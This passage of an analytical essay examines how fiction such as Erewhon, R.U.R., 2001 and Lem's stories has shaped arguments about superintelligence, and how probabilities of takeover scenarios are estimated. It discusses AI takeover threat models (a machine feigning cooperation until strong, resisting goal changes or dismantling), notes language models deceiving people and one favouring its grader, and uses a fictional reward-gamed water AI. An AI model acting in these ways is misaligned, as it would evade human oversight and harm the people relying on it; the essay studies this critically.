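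Politicians could still be distracted, since neither study tested them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, the power of large technology companies, or the infrastructure AI depends on. They also describe the idea's influence on governments. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Critics said such bills directed American policy towards speculative threats.

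These examples show that the warnings reached politicians, but not that they displaced other concerns. The European Union's AI Act regulates both the use of AI in hiring and policing and the most powerful general-purpose models. Safety tests and legal liability could also help people harmed by existing systems, depending on how legislators define harm.

Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's dismissal of the danger as religious speculation and his opposition to rules based on it. His influence in Washington may well illustrate elite power over AI, but it is a poor example of fear of superintelligence.

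Warnings about superintelligence might also divert money. Open Philanthropy's $196 million would have paid for a great deal of research on biased algorithms, but that research lost money only if the foundation would otherwise have funded it. By 2021 the foundation was also giving large sums to prevent pandemics. If it would otherwise have spent the $196 million on more of that work, its AI safety grants took nothing from the people Crawford was worried about.

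## Whether fiction distorts judgement about AI

Some critics dismiss the fear of superintelligence as science fiction. The charge has some historical basis. Writers imagined machines taking over long before anyone could build a computer, and several people who developed the theory read such stories, advised film-makers or wrote novels themselves.

### Novelists, film-makers and theorists

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country apply Darwin's theory of evolution to machines and come to fear that machines will take over, so they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler later called the reasoning a "specious misuse of analogy". Alan Turing took it more seriously, writing in 1951 that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would probably take control at some stage, as in Butler's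 novel.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1921). His robots are organic rather than mechanical, and a factory makes them as the cheapest possible labour. The factory's director promises plenty for everyone, but workers lose their jobs, governments use robots as soldiers, and the robots finally turn on humanity. The play is more about industrial production than intelligence. Once the secret recipe burns, the robots cannot make copies of themselves, let alone improve themselves like the machines in Good's argument.

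Good observed in his 1965 paper that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed whether an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". In September of that year Stanley Kubrick, who was preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, sent a colleague a memo asking for a "mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces the memo. Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the finished film, a spaceship computer called HAL 9000 kills most of the crew. IBM withdrew its support for the project when it learned the plot.

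Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, developed Good's idea into the "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay. He meant a point beyond which superhuman intelligence would make the future impossible to foresee. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids describing such an event by having its characters skip over it in suspended time and emerge to find the Earth almost empty. Vinge doubted that writers could realistically portray minds far greater than their own, which is a reason to distrust any story with a superintelligent character.

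### What an idea's origin can show

Wilks, a computer scientist, called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Wilks suspected that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, inspired this scenario, because HAL, like Bostrom's AI, was the only one of its kind, was good at everything, and had a fixed goal that the crew did not know about.

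Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the whole theory of superintelligence comes from fiction, not science. In her view, Turing, Good and their successors took figurative stories literally. She sees the fear of rogue machines as a psychological displacement that spares people in the AI industry from facing the social and environmental damage they cause.

Grba is more moderate. He accepts that science fiction and technology influence each other, and that stories can supply metaphors and thought experiments. But he does not think popular drama can provide valid forecasts, and he warns that it can make some ideas so appealing to engineers that they neglect the alternatives. Cegłowski would probably agree with much of this, although he recommends reading better novelists, such as Stanisław Lem, rather than reading less fiction.

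An idea can come from a novel and still be true. Szilárd read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, about a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later tested the idea, and it worked. The novel was right about the general danger but wrong about the details, since Wells's bombs went on exploding for weeks and nobody has ever built one like that.

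One way to test an argument that mentions a story is to remove the story and check whether the reasoning is still complete. Turing's is complete without *Erewhon*, because his reasons were that machines do not die and can learn from one another. Good's is too, because it rests on the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity.

The resemblance between HAL and Bostrom's machine is also weak evidence that Bostrom took his scenario from the film. His argument derives from Good's, and Kubrick consulted Good, so the film and the book could resemble each other even if Bostrom had never seen *2001*. Wilks's better objections do not depend on HAL. He asks why there would be only one superintelligence and why its goals would never change. Bostrom answers the second question by arguing that a machine with a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal.

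Heffernan could be right about some people's motives, but that would not affect their argument. She also supports her diagnosis by interpreting the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), in which a robot boy insists that stories are real, as a comment on the AI industry. This may be a good reading of the film, but the film is not evidence about the industry, just as *The Terminator* is not evidence about AI.

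The origin of an idea still matters. If many people fear AI because they have seen the same films, their agreement is not independent evidence of danger. Theorists may also have kept features that a dramatist needed, such as a single villain, a secret plan or a sudden betrayal, so those features deserve extra scrutiny.

### Fictional evidence and the good-story bias

Yudkowsky, who has done more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, also wrote a well-known warning against learning about AI from films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" They do not believe the film, but they use its invented war as evidence, as if it had happened on another planet.

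Yudkowsky admits that he has also treated fiction as evidence. Someone once argued that brain implants would not make people much more intelligent, because a character in *Marooned in Realtime* had advanced implants and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a person who had never existed.

A novelist also has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black disc from Stonehenge.

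A story can mislead even people who do not believe it, because it influences which possibilities they consider. Yudkowsky explains this in bits of information, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Finding one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and after the first 98 only four remain. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all the work of deciding which futures deserve attention.

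Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), describes a related error that he calls "good-story bias". If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories. Film-makers often show heroes fighting off monsters or robot warriors, but they rarely show humanity dying out without warning, because that would be dull to watch. Bostrom therefore recommends giving more weight to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. He thinks this might raise the overall estimate of extinction risk.

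Correcting for good-story bias, the tendency to overrate futures that make good stories, might also lower estimates of the danger from AI. Some boring futures are safe, such as one in which AI improves slowly, or one in which a dangerous model fails a test and its developer quietly withdraws it. The correction lowers the probability assigned to a robot war, but it does not determine how much of that probability should go to sudden extinction and how much to a safe, boring future.

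Vivid stories are also easy to remember, and people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that journalists put a Terminator into every early article about the institute's work on AI. She regards the image as an obstacle because it makes people imagine a malicious machine, and the argument that AI is dangerous does not require malice.

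The same habit of mind can make people too calm. Yudkowsky (2008) points out that nobody has experienced human extinction, so people may underestimate its probability. Similarly, people who have experienced only minor floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen. When dams protect people from minor floods, they build on the flood plain.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

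Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but never more likely to be true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents chose the second answer.

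The second answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If five women in a hundred like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this error the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people judge probability partly by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

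Some psychologists reply that people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. The error also becomes much less common when the question is about numbers of women instead of probabilities.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments largely avoids the objection about wording. *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts that they split 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in July 1982 into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its forecast required an extra event. Each analyst saw only one forecast, so comparing the two could not have changed how the analysts interpreted them. The invasion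 gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, which probably made the break easier to imagine.

A story about an AI takeover combines many events in the same way. Suppose the story has ten steps: a company builds a very capable model, the model acquires a dangerous goal, it passes its safety tests anyway, and so on until the model wins. Suppose also that each step is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened.

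| Steps completed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

A reader could correctly judge each step likely, but the whole story would have only about an 11% chance of happening. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%. The same arithmetic applies to scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027*.

However, an ending can be more likely than any one story that leads to it, because other stories may end the same way. If five such stories each have an 11% chance, and no two can both happen, the shared ending has a chance of about 54%. Some steps may also be unnecessary. If the first four steps alone would lead to the ending, its chance is at least 41%, whatever happens in the other six.

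Multiplying steps can also produce misleadingly low numbers. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes this criticism of a blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger lists five ways in which humanity might avoid disaster:

- Nobody ever builds a superintelligence (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to make it safe (70%).
- If not, better alignment methods work (70%).
- If they fail too, a near miss persuades people to shut the dangerous systems down (60%).
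- Even then, the AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Harms argues that failure at one stage should change the estimates for the later ones. For example, if ordinary training does not make a superintelligence safe, alignment may be harder than the blogger thought, which would make better methods less likely to work. The list also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a person using an obedient superintelligence to kill people, to which the blogger separately gives an 8% chance. People who are unsure also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything seem unlikely.

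Harms shows that the same method can make disaster seem likely. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any year, if it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving a hundred years is then only 37%.

The blogger had anticipated the criticism and answered that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying the probabilities at all. People do make both mistakes, but the blogger's result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. Lowering the three middle estimates to 50% raises the chance of disaster from 2.6% to 9%.

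### Studies of people who watch science fiction

These arguments show how fiction could mislead people, but not how often it does. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) focus on what fiction allows people to imagine, as well as what it leads them to expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

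Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

The students found it much easier to describe bad futures than good ones. They talked about uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third sometimes just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their good futures were usually vague or close to the present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

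But most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated real problems. Six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and two thought it was highly realistic. The students generally expected the worst scenarios to be 100 to 200 years away, if they happened at all. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT.

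The study is good evidence that these students used films to think about AI, but weaker evidence that films caused the imagination gap. Vicsek and Pinter did not compare the students with people who had never encountered such stories. Good futures may also be harder to describe than bad ones whatever the subject, because less goes wrong in them.

Scientific American writes that entertainment "strongly shapes" people's perceptions of AI, citing a University of Texas at Austin study that used focus groups and an online survey of Americans. People who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a tool of surveillance. This is a correlation, and the influence could run the other way, since people who already expect a robot apocalypse will probably find films about one realistic.

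Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing cause and effect in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2018. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, but this was also only a correlation. However, when Young and Carpenter reminded the heaviest viewers of the films before asking for their opinions, those viewers' opposition grew stronger. This suggests that fiction can affect political opinions, at least briefly and among enthusiasts. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because autonomous weapons resemble the machines in the films far more closely than a language model does.

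### Whether lawmakers should discount fiction's influence

According to one legal argument, lawmakers should take account of fiction's distorting influence before they regulate AI. For decades, films and television series have shown computers and androids that rebel and kill people, and social science research suggests that such stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. The resulting fear could lead to costly policies. A moratorium on advanced AI might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo. Licences might discourage innovation and make a country's companies less competitive.

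These drawbacks are worth considering, but they don't depend on whether fiction has influenced anyone's view of AI. A preference for existing arrangements can also keep AI unregulated. It is also unclear whether lawmakers should give more or less weight to concerns that resemble fiction. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like the plot of a film, and a lawmaker who discounted everything that resembled science fiction could make that error worse. Lawmakers would do better to judge a claim by its evidence than to guess how much of its appeal comes from films.

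Bareis and colleagues worry that takeover scenarios which "sound like the plot of science-fiction blockbusters" increasingly influence policy. In their view, nobody can verify or refute these scenarios, so readers can only ask how plausible they are. They want researchers and regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the companies, infrastructure and institutions that any future AI would depend on.

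The influence on policy is real, but it does not show that fiction was responsible. When von der Leyen warned the European Parliament about extinction, she was repeating a statement that prominent AI researchers had signed. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed articles in two databases, so they missed later experiments that bear on parts of the scenario, such as one in which o3 increasingly favoured its grader.

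Their review does show that many of the papers connect losing control of AI with consciousness or similar mental states, an idea that is common in films but unnecessary to the argument that AI is dangerous. One paper treats machines becoming self-conscious as the boundary between the short and the long term, and another predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Kubrick said that HAL was meant to convey a world of machines with the same emotional potential as people. A regulator who waited for signs of consciousness could miss a dangerous system that lacked them.

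## Proposals to use speculative fiction and the replies to them

Cegłowski thinks films and novels have distorted the debate about AI, and he wants people to read better fiction. Near the end of his talk, posted on Idle Words, he asks how to fix an industry where people frighten themselves with imaginary machines, and answers, "We need better scifi!"

### The call for better science fiction

Cegłowski thinks the right books already exist. He calls English-language science fiction terrible and recommends the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem and the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. He says Lem's work has been translated well into English and only needs better distribution. All three writers grew up in difficult circumstances, lived through the war, and then had to express their ideas obliquely in a totalitarian society. Cegłowski believes this taught them "the limits of Utopian thinking",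 which he thinks Western writers seldom understand. He makes an exception for Stanley Kubrick, but says British and American science fiction hardly ever shows humility about what people can do with technology.

Cegłowski's proposal combines two claims, that humble science fiction is rare in the West and that reading it would make technologists less prone to fantasies about superintelligence. He offers no evidence for the second claim, and his critics have mostly disputed the first.

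In *Frankenstein's Children*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Farrell (2016) praised the talk but called Cegłowski's view of Western science fiction "flat out wrong". He pointed out that the genre arguably begins with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a novel about utopian science that goes wrong. He also named more than a dozen later writers with similar concerns, none of them, he said, peripheral to the genre. They include Ursula Le Guin, whose novel *The Dispossessed* helped create a literature of ambiguous utopias, and Philip K. Dick, whose novel *Ubik* has a door that demands money before it will open.

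Farrell's readers added objections. One recalled that Lem had exempted Dick from a general attack on Western science fiction, calling him "a visionary among charlatans". Another liked the Strugatskys' early work precisely because it was moderately utopian. A third found it odd that someone who dismissed the dangers of AI would praise Kubrick, since HAL is a good example of a machine whose designers did not build in enough safety.

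Farrell's list refutes the claim that humble science fiction is rare in English and makes the claim about readers harder to believe. Technologists have been able to buy Le Guin and Dick for half a century, so a shortage of good books cannot explain their beliefs. Cegłowski could answer that they read the wrong books or read the right ones badly, but better distribution would not fix the second problem.

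Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…*, a sympathetic essay from 2017, describes the proposal as a call for more realistic science fiction that teaches readers what is possible. This changes the proposal's meaning, because one of Lem's best-known novels is about a thinking ocean, and humility about technology differs from confidence that a technology is impossible. The essay also urges people to listen to the sceptical consensus of AI experts. No such consensus exists now, since researchers as prominent as Hinton and Bengio have called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

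The novelist Cory Doctorow recommended the talk on Boing Boing but did not take up its call for better fiction. He had written about the Singularity himself, in a novella with Ben Rosenbaum and a novel with Charlie Stross, and he offered an explanation of its appeal. He wrote that people enjoy believing in progress and thinking that a field has moved beyond human understanding when it has only moved beyond their own, and that rich people enjoy believing that their privileges serve a better future for everyone. If Doctorow is right, people believe these stories partly because the stories flatter them, and readers who want flattery can ignore less flattering fiction such as Lem's.

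### What Lem and the Strugatskys wrote

Lem set out his own views on machine minds in *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 work of non-fiction that Brown (2026) quotes at length in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*. Lem thought people could create an intelligent machine without understanding how it worked, because evolution had produced human brains without any understanding. He saw promise in perceptrons, early artificial neural networks that learned to recognise letters and digits. Brown thinks this anticipated deep learning. The comparison is fair in one important respect, since developers now train networks whose inner workings they do not understand. However, they do this by calculating corrections to the network, not by Darwinian selection.

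Lem also imagined a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers. It understands nothing and cannot follow a conversation, so its designer enables it to recognise the same question in different words, then to link facts and draw conclusions, until it becomes an ordinary intelligent machine. Lem saw no definite moment at which the gramophone began to think.

Lem rejected the idea that thinking machines would revolt, which he considered a myth that came from imagining machines as people. This supports Cegłowski, but Lem also expected "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today", so his views don't justify dismissing concerns about AI.

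In his story *Golem XIV* (1973), people create a superintelligence through a kind of machine evolution. The American military tries to give its new computers fixed values, including the national interest and obedience to the president. Golem announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and does not change its mind when officers threaten to dismantle it. Curiosity is the only thing it shares with people. It has no interest in power, and the narrator remarks that this is why humanity is safe from such machines.

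Golem resembles Cegłowski's brilliant roommate, who never tried to conquer anything. Otherwise the story fits Bostrom's argument better. People build a superintelligence, fail to give it the goals they chose, and survive only because its actual goals happen to be harmless. Bostrom would also ask why a curious machine doesn't try to prevent its own dismantling, since it could learn nothing afterwards. The story doesn't explain this, and Lem didn't need to, because he was inventing a character, not predicting how a machine would behave.

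*The Cyberiad* (1965) is a collection of comic tales about two robot inventors. In one, Trurl wants to build a machine that writes poetry and decides he must first reproduce the civilisation that forms a poet's mind, so he simulates the history of the universe. A reader quoted in *Stanisław Lem's "A Perfect Vacuum"*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, recalls that Trurl reaches the first ice age before he starts on civilisation. Developers of language models found it easier to train them on what civilisation had already written. When Trurl later tries to dismantle the machine, it pleads for its life in such moving verse that he bursts into tears and runs away. This scene is closer to MIRI's view that a machine could get its way through words alone than to Cegłowski's example of Hawking and his cat.

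MIRI answered Cegłowski's recommendation of Lem by quoting *The Investigation*, a detective novel from 1959. A character describes an arms race in which weapons eventually reach their limit, so each side tries to improve the brain that commands them. The character reasons that a chess computer that looks ten moves ahead always beats one that looks eight or nine ahead, so each side builds a bigger machine. The machine then asks for resources, such as more steel of a certain kind. A parliament that stops to debate the request may let the enemy get ahead, so parliaments lose the power to decide, and the two machines end up using everyone else as pawns.

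MIRI concedes that Lem might not have endorsed this view, but the passage shows that he was thinking about such dangers. It also describes how two rivals, each afraid to slow down, could lose control even without malice, consciousness or a sudden intelligence explosion. Readers can judge that reasoning without knowing what Lem believed.

The Strugatskys' novels support Cegłowski more strongly. In *Roadside Picnic*, aliens briefly visit Earth and leave objects behind. People scavenge and sell these objects, and some die from them, without learning what they are for. In *Hard to Be a God*, observers from a peaceful future Earth live among the people of a medieval planet but cannot make its society just, despite their superior knowledge. A reader who expects intelligence to solve political problems could learn something from both books.

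In *After 100 Years, Stanisław Lem Is Having His Moment* (2021), Gioia observes that Lem's stories are all about ignorance. Their heroes are often scientists, but they never really understand their situation. Lem also made fun of forecasters. In his novella *The Futurological Congress* (1971), as The Paris Review recounts, experts meet in Costa Rica to prevent a planetary disaster, and rioting breaks out in the streets as a Swiss professor explains that humanity will soon turn to cannibalism. These books support Cegłowski's call for humility, but that call, like his comparison with alchemy, counts against confident forecasts on both sides.

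### Four purposes and how each can fail

Cegłowski does not say what better fiction should do, and a story that is good for one purpose may be useless for another. The table uses the example of an AI that manages a town's water supply.

| Purpose | A story about the water AI | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| To warn | The town rewards the AI for reducing leaks, so it lowers the pressure at night, and firefighters find the hydrants almost dry | The harm could not happen in this way, or readers guard against the wrong thing |
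| To widen the range of imagined futures | The AI runs the reservoirs in a strange rhythm that works better than any engineer's plan, and nobody can explain why | Readers imagine only the futures they imagined before |
| To design a future to aim at | Residents vote on who gets water first in a drought, the AI publishes its plans, and an engineer can overrule it | Nobody could get there from here, or the people who would live there would not want it |
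| To test a concept | The AI does exactly what its operator intends, and the operator intends to cut off a district that voted against him | The conclusion does not follow, or the author has built it into the set-up |

Only some of these purposes require the events to be likely. A warning can succeed even if the disaster never happens, because people may have prevented it. Such success is hard to prove, since the disaster might not have happened anyway. The way the disaster comes about must at least be realistic. MIRI complains that science fiction often shows wars between people and machines that either side could win, because an even contest makes better drama. Someone who took such a war as a warning might wrongly prepare for an even fight.

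The story about the operator does not have to be likely. It tests the idea that a machine is safe if it does what its operators intend, and one imaginable case is enough to show that such a machine gives no protection against a bad operator. By contrast, a town that wants to copy the water system, with its voting and published plans, needs to know what it would cost, who would maintain it, and what happens when residents vote to keep all the water for themselves.

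### What the programmes have produced

The Future of Life Institute, whose Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition, has also paid people to imagine good futures with AI. Its worldbuilding contest asked teams to describe the year 2045, assuming that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years and that the world was not a dystopia. According to Scientific American, one imagined future had a central AI that distributed goods fairly, another had digital nations without geographical borders, and a third had artificial governance programs that advocated peace.

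The institute also supported the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which rewarded television scripts about fair uses of AI. In the script that won the first contest, in 2022, a once-in-a-generation murder disturbs a near-utopian town where AI serves every resident equally. Javorsky argues that people cannot steer towards good futures they have not imagined.

These entries show that people can imagine good futures when asked, which is relevant to the difficulty the students in Budapest had. They are less useful as plans, because the contest's rules assumed that people had already survived the arrival of very capable AI, and the main dispute is whether they would. A fair system for distributing goods is worth describing, but describing it does not show how to make an AI run it faithfully.

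*AI 2041* (2021) stays closer to existing technology. The novelist Chen Qiufan wrote its ten stories, and Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, followed each with an essay on the technology in it. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton (2024) quotes Chen's view that stories can serve as a warning and spark empathy. In "The Golden Elephant", an Indian family joins an insurance scheme whose premiums change with the family's behaviour. The premium rises when the teenage daughter becomes close to a boy of lower caste. The system was designed only to reduce the cost of claims, not to enforce caste, but it had found a pattern in data from an unequal society.

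This meets the table's standard for a good warning because the harm follows from how such systems learn. Unlike a novel alone, Lee's essays also let readers separate what the technology can do from what Chen invented.

*Re-Envisioning Superintelligence using Generative AI and Science Fiction* (2025), a conference paper listed among the University of Cambridge's publications, tries to widen the range of imagined futures. It proposes a superintelligence that develops together with humanity, in a relationship of symbiosis and creative play, as an alternative to both rigid safety constraints and benevolent paternalism. The paper draws on Lem's *Solaris* and *The Cyberiad*, Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids*, Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* and Greg Egan's *Permutation City*.

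The choice of novels makes that hope look fragile. In *Solaris*, generations of scientists fail to communicate with the thinking ocean, which torments them with living copies of people from their memories. In *The Humanoids*, robots ordered to protect people from harm stop them from doing almost anything. The novels do widen the range of imagined outcomes beyond a machine that kills everyone and one that solves every problem, but they provide no evidence that a superintelligence would want to play, or that people could manage without safety constraints if it did not.

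The political scientist Isabella Hermann recommends stories she calls "anti-dystopias". According to Sönnichsen's (2026) review of Hermann's book *Zukunft ohne Angst* ("Future Without Fear"), these stories begin with a catastrophe that grows out of present problems, but the characters can still change what happens next, and they do not end up in a perfect society. Hermann's main example is Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), in which people respond to climate disasters with new institutions that conflict with one another and only partly work.

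An anti-dystopia about the water AI might begin after a drought in which the system cut off the wrong district. Residents would argue over new rules, get some of them wrong and try again. Such a story seems more useful to a town council than one about a perfect system or a poisoned reservoir, because councils spend much of their time repairing things. However, Sönnichsen notes that Hermann says little about how the hope in these stories comes to have an effect in parliaments and other institutions. He also finds it unclear whether the anti-dystopia is a genre or a way of reading existing books.

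### Machine learning, talking robots and advertisements

Walton doubts that science fiction is a good place to think about AI. He looked mainly at short stories from the previous ten years and found that most ignored machine learning and were still about whether a machine can feel, love or rebel. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning", for example, is about robots that build a space elevator and turn against their masters. Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* borrows the idea that AI systems are opaque, but its narrator is a robot who reflects on her life, explains herself well and is opaque only in the way that people are.

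Walton mainly worries that many of the harms caused by AI have no human equivalent, so a story about a robot with feelings cannot represent them. Suppose the water AI learns from meter readings, and the meters in a poor district are old and record too little. The AI then underestimates how much water the district needs and sends less. Because no character in this story is angry, ambitious or cruel, the harm is hard to dramatise and easy to overlook. One of Farrell's readers had made a related point in 2016, when he praised Stross's novel *Rule 34* for an AI that is dangerous because it keeps pursuing its original task a little too broadly. He regretted that the book had not sold better.

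Walton's objection has lost some of its force since he published his essay in January 2024. Language models now hold conversations, pursue long tasks and sometimes deceive people, so a fictional machine that does these things is no longer so far from machine learning. But a writer who gives such a machine human motives may still mislead readers about where the behaviour comes from. "The Golden Elephant" shows that a badly chosen objective can make a good story.

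Another objection is that companies can use hopeful stories as advertisements. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (July 2026), Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert describe how executives borrow from science fiction to make unfinished products seem familiar and inevitable. Sam Altman said that AI is what people have always wanted, and that "Sci-Fi has been talking about this for a very long time". Jeff Bezos introduced a delivery drone by saying that it looked like science fiction but was not. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert say that in both cases the industry keeps the gadget without the social criticism.

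Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues give another example in *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (July 2026). During a presentation of ChatGPT in 2024, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI. The AI turns out to be in love with hundreds of other people and then leaves him, so the reference works as an advertisement for a companion only if people forget the ending.

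The objection applies to some hopeful stories more than others. A company selling the water AI could put the story about voting and published plans in its brochure without promising to provide either. It would be less willing to include a version in which residents discover who profits from the system and vote to replace it. Frightening stories can also serve as advertisements, because a machine that might conquer the world sounds very capable.

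### How a thought experiment differs from a story

Writers on AI often defend an unlikely scenario by calling it a thought experiment. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, published in July, argue that this term should mean something stricter. They contrast thought experiments with the speculative methods that designers use. Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Talk Futures*, describe three of these methods:

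- Speculative design uses objects and scenarios to ask "what if?"
- Critical design uses provocative objects to start an argument about technology.
- Design fiction places an imagined technology in a detailed story about the people who use it.

A designer could, for instance, print a water bill dated 2040 with a surcharge for "low civic priority" and ask residents what they think of it. The bill succeeds if it starts a useful discussion. Sanchez and colleagues warn that work on distant futures often skips the steps that would lead to them.

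Ajmani and colleagues describe a thought experiment as an argument in which the author states a proposition, imagines a case, changes one feature of the case and draws a conclusion. Once the author has described the case, they stop worldbuilding and only deduce, and it does not matter how likely the case is.

Ajmani and colleagues' own example concerns value-sensitive design, an approach in which designers should value the perspective of every stakeholder, meaning anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. They imagine software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who uses it is a stakeholder, but so is the owner of a private prison, who earns more if the software leads judges to imprison more people. They conclude that the definition includes too many people. In the water example, it would include a company that sells bottled water and profits whenever the taps run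 dry.

They propose three tests for such an argument. It is tractable if the imagined case bears on the proposition without making the answer trivial. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. They illustrate tractability with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle argued that a computer could likewise produce the right answers without understanding them. If the person were only looking up digits of pi, the case would be useless, because nobody thinks that task requires understanding.

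The argument about the prison owner seems valid, but its premises are open to dispute. Someone who defends value-sensitive design could say that valuing a perspective means hearing it rather than obeying it, and that a town might learn something from listening to the bottled-water company. This disagreement is productive because the thought experiment makes clear which premise people need to discuss.

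By this standard, the paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment only when it is used to test which goals are possible. Anyone who uses it to predict what real systems will do is making a forecast, which needs evidence. Ajmani and colleagues draw a similar limit for their own field, arguing that researchers have to ask people what they think rather than imagine their answers.

### Experiments on technologies that do not exist

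Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose studying how people respond to a technology before it arrives. In "science fiction science", researchers place volunteers in a simulated future, vary one feature of it between groups, and measure what the volunteers think and do. Rahwan and colleagues want to escape David Collingridge's dilemma that people can most easily change a technology when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects.

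Their best-known example concerns driverless cars. In online surveys published in 2016, the same three researchers asked people to imagine a car that had to sacrifice either its passenger or a larger group of pedestrians. Some participants also read about laws that would require the car to save as many lives as possible. The researchers asked which choice participants considered moral, whether they supported the laws, and whether they would buy the car.

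In one survey, 76% of participants said it was more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers, and they were less willing to buy a driverless car if the law required it to minimise deaths. If driverless cars were safer than human drivers, such a law could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying them. A novelist could have imagined this conflict between what people consider moral and what they want to buy, but the surveys showed that it existed among participants.

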